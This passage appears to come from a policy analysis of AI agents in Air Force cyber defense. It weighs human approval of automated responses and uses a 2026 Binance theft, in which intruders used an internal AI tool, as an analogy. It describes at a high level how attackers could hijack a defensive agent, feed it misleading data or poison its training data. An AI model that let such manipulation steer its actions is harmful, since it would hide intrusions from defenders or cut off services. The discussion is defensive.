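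Under the Air Force's doctrine note on AI, as the security company ObjectSecurity summarizes it, leaders should decide how much human judgment a task needs. More autonomy may be acceptable when the risk is low, but human control becomes critical when it is high. This is sensible but hard to apply during an intrusion, because acting and waiting can both be risky. If defenders disconnect a logistics server, they might stop a mission, but an intruder might also stop it if they leave the server connected.

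Approving responses in advance still leaves the decision to a commander, who makes it before the attack, when there is time to ask what each system does. The commander might let software isolate any office laptop for ten minutes, require a duty officer's consent for a logistics server, and forbid automatic action on fuel controllers. To write such rules, the Air Force needs to know which missions depend on which machines, so responding this quickly depends on the mission tracing in the second line of effort.

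Human approval also protects the network only if the person approving has time to think. An officer who gets 100 requests a day and has ten seconds for each will probably approve nearly all of them. But an analyst who trusts agents too little and rechecks everything they report saves no time. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, concludes that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Of these, permissions would shorten the 30-minute wait most directly.

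### The Binance theft

Defenders who give AI tools wide access also give attackers something new to hijack. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied responsibility.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.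 Nine days later they began moving the money, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were familiar, and "none of it required a model". Binance has not said that the tool was defensive, so the case is only an analogy for what could happen to the Air Force. But a defensive agent would be at least as attractive a target, because it would need to read data from across the network and be able to lock accounts or disconnect machines. An intruder who controlled it could hide from the sensors or make it cut off the tanker schedule.

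An attacker might be able to mislead an agent without taking it over, because agents that look for intruders have to read data that intruders produce. Misleading data could cause an agent to mistake an attack for routine maintenance. ObjectSecurity's summary of the Air Force note also lists data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from.

The theft is also a good test of the timing condition. No officer could have analyzed an alert and approved a response in the four minutes it took to empty the first wallets. But the hackers had been on the second engineer's computer since September, so even a slow response would have been fast enough in the weeks before the theft. The defenders missed that chance because their security software did not detect the malware, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

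A quicker response would have saved most of the money even after the theft began. The first transactions, which alerted Binance, took almost $400 million, or about 6% of the total. Binance said it then lost valuable time working out special procedures for revoking access while the attack continued. Procedures approved in advance would have addressed that delay, with or without AI.

Binance had already advertised more than 100 AI models in its anti-fraud controls (Binance), though detecting fraud differs from monitoring engineers' laptops. It responded to the theft by expanding its use of AI to detect unusual behavior and tightening controls on devices and wallets.

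The Air Force could limit the danger by treating each defensive agent as another user of a zero trust network. An agent that can isolate office laptops at one base, but cannot touch servers or change its own permissions, would be much less useful to a hijacker, though defenders would need more agents or more people to cover the rest. The House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill, which may make such failures easier to learn from.
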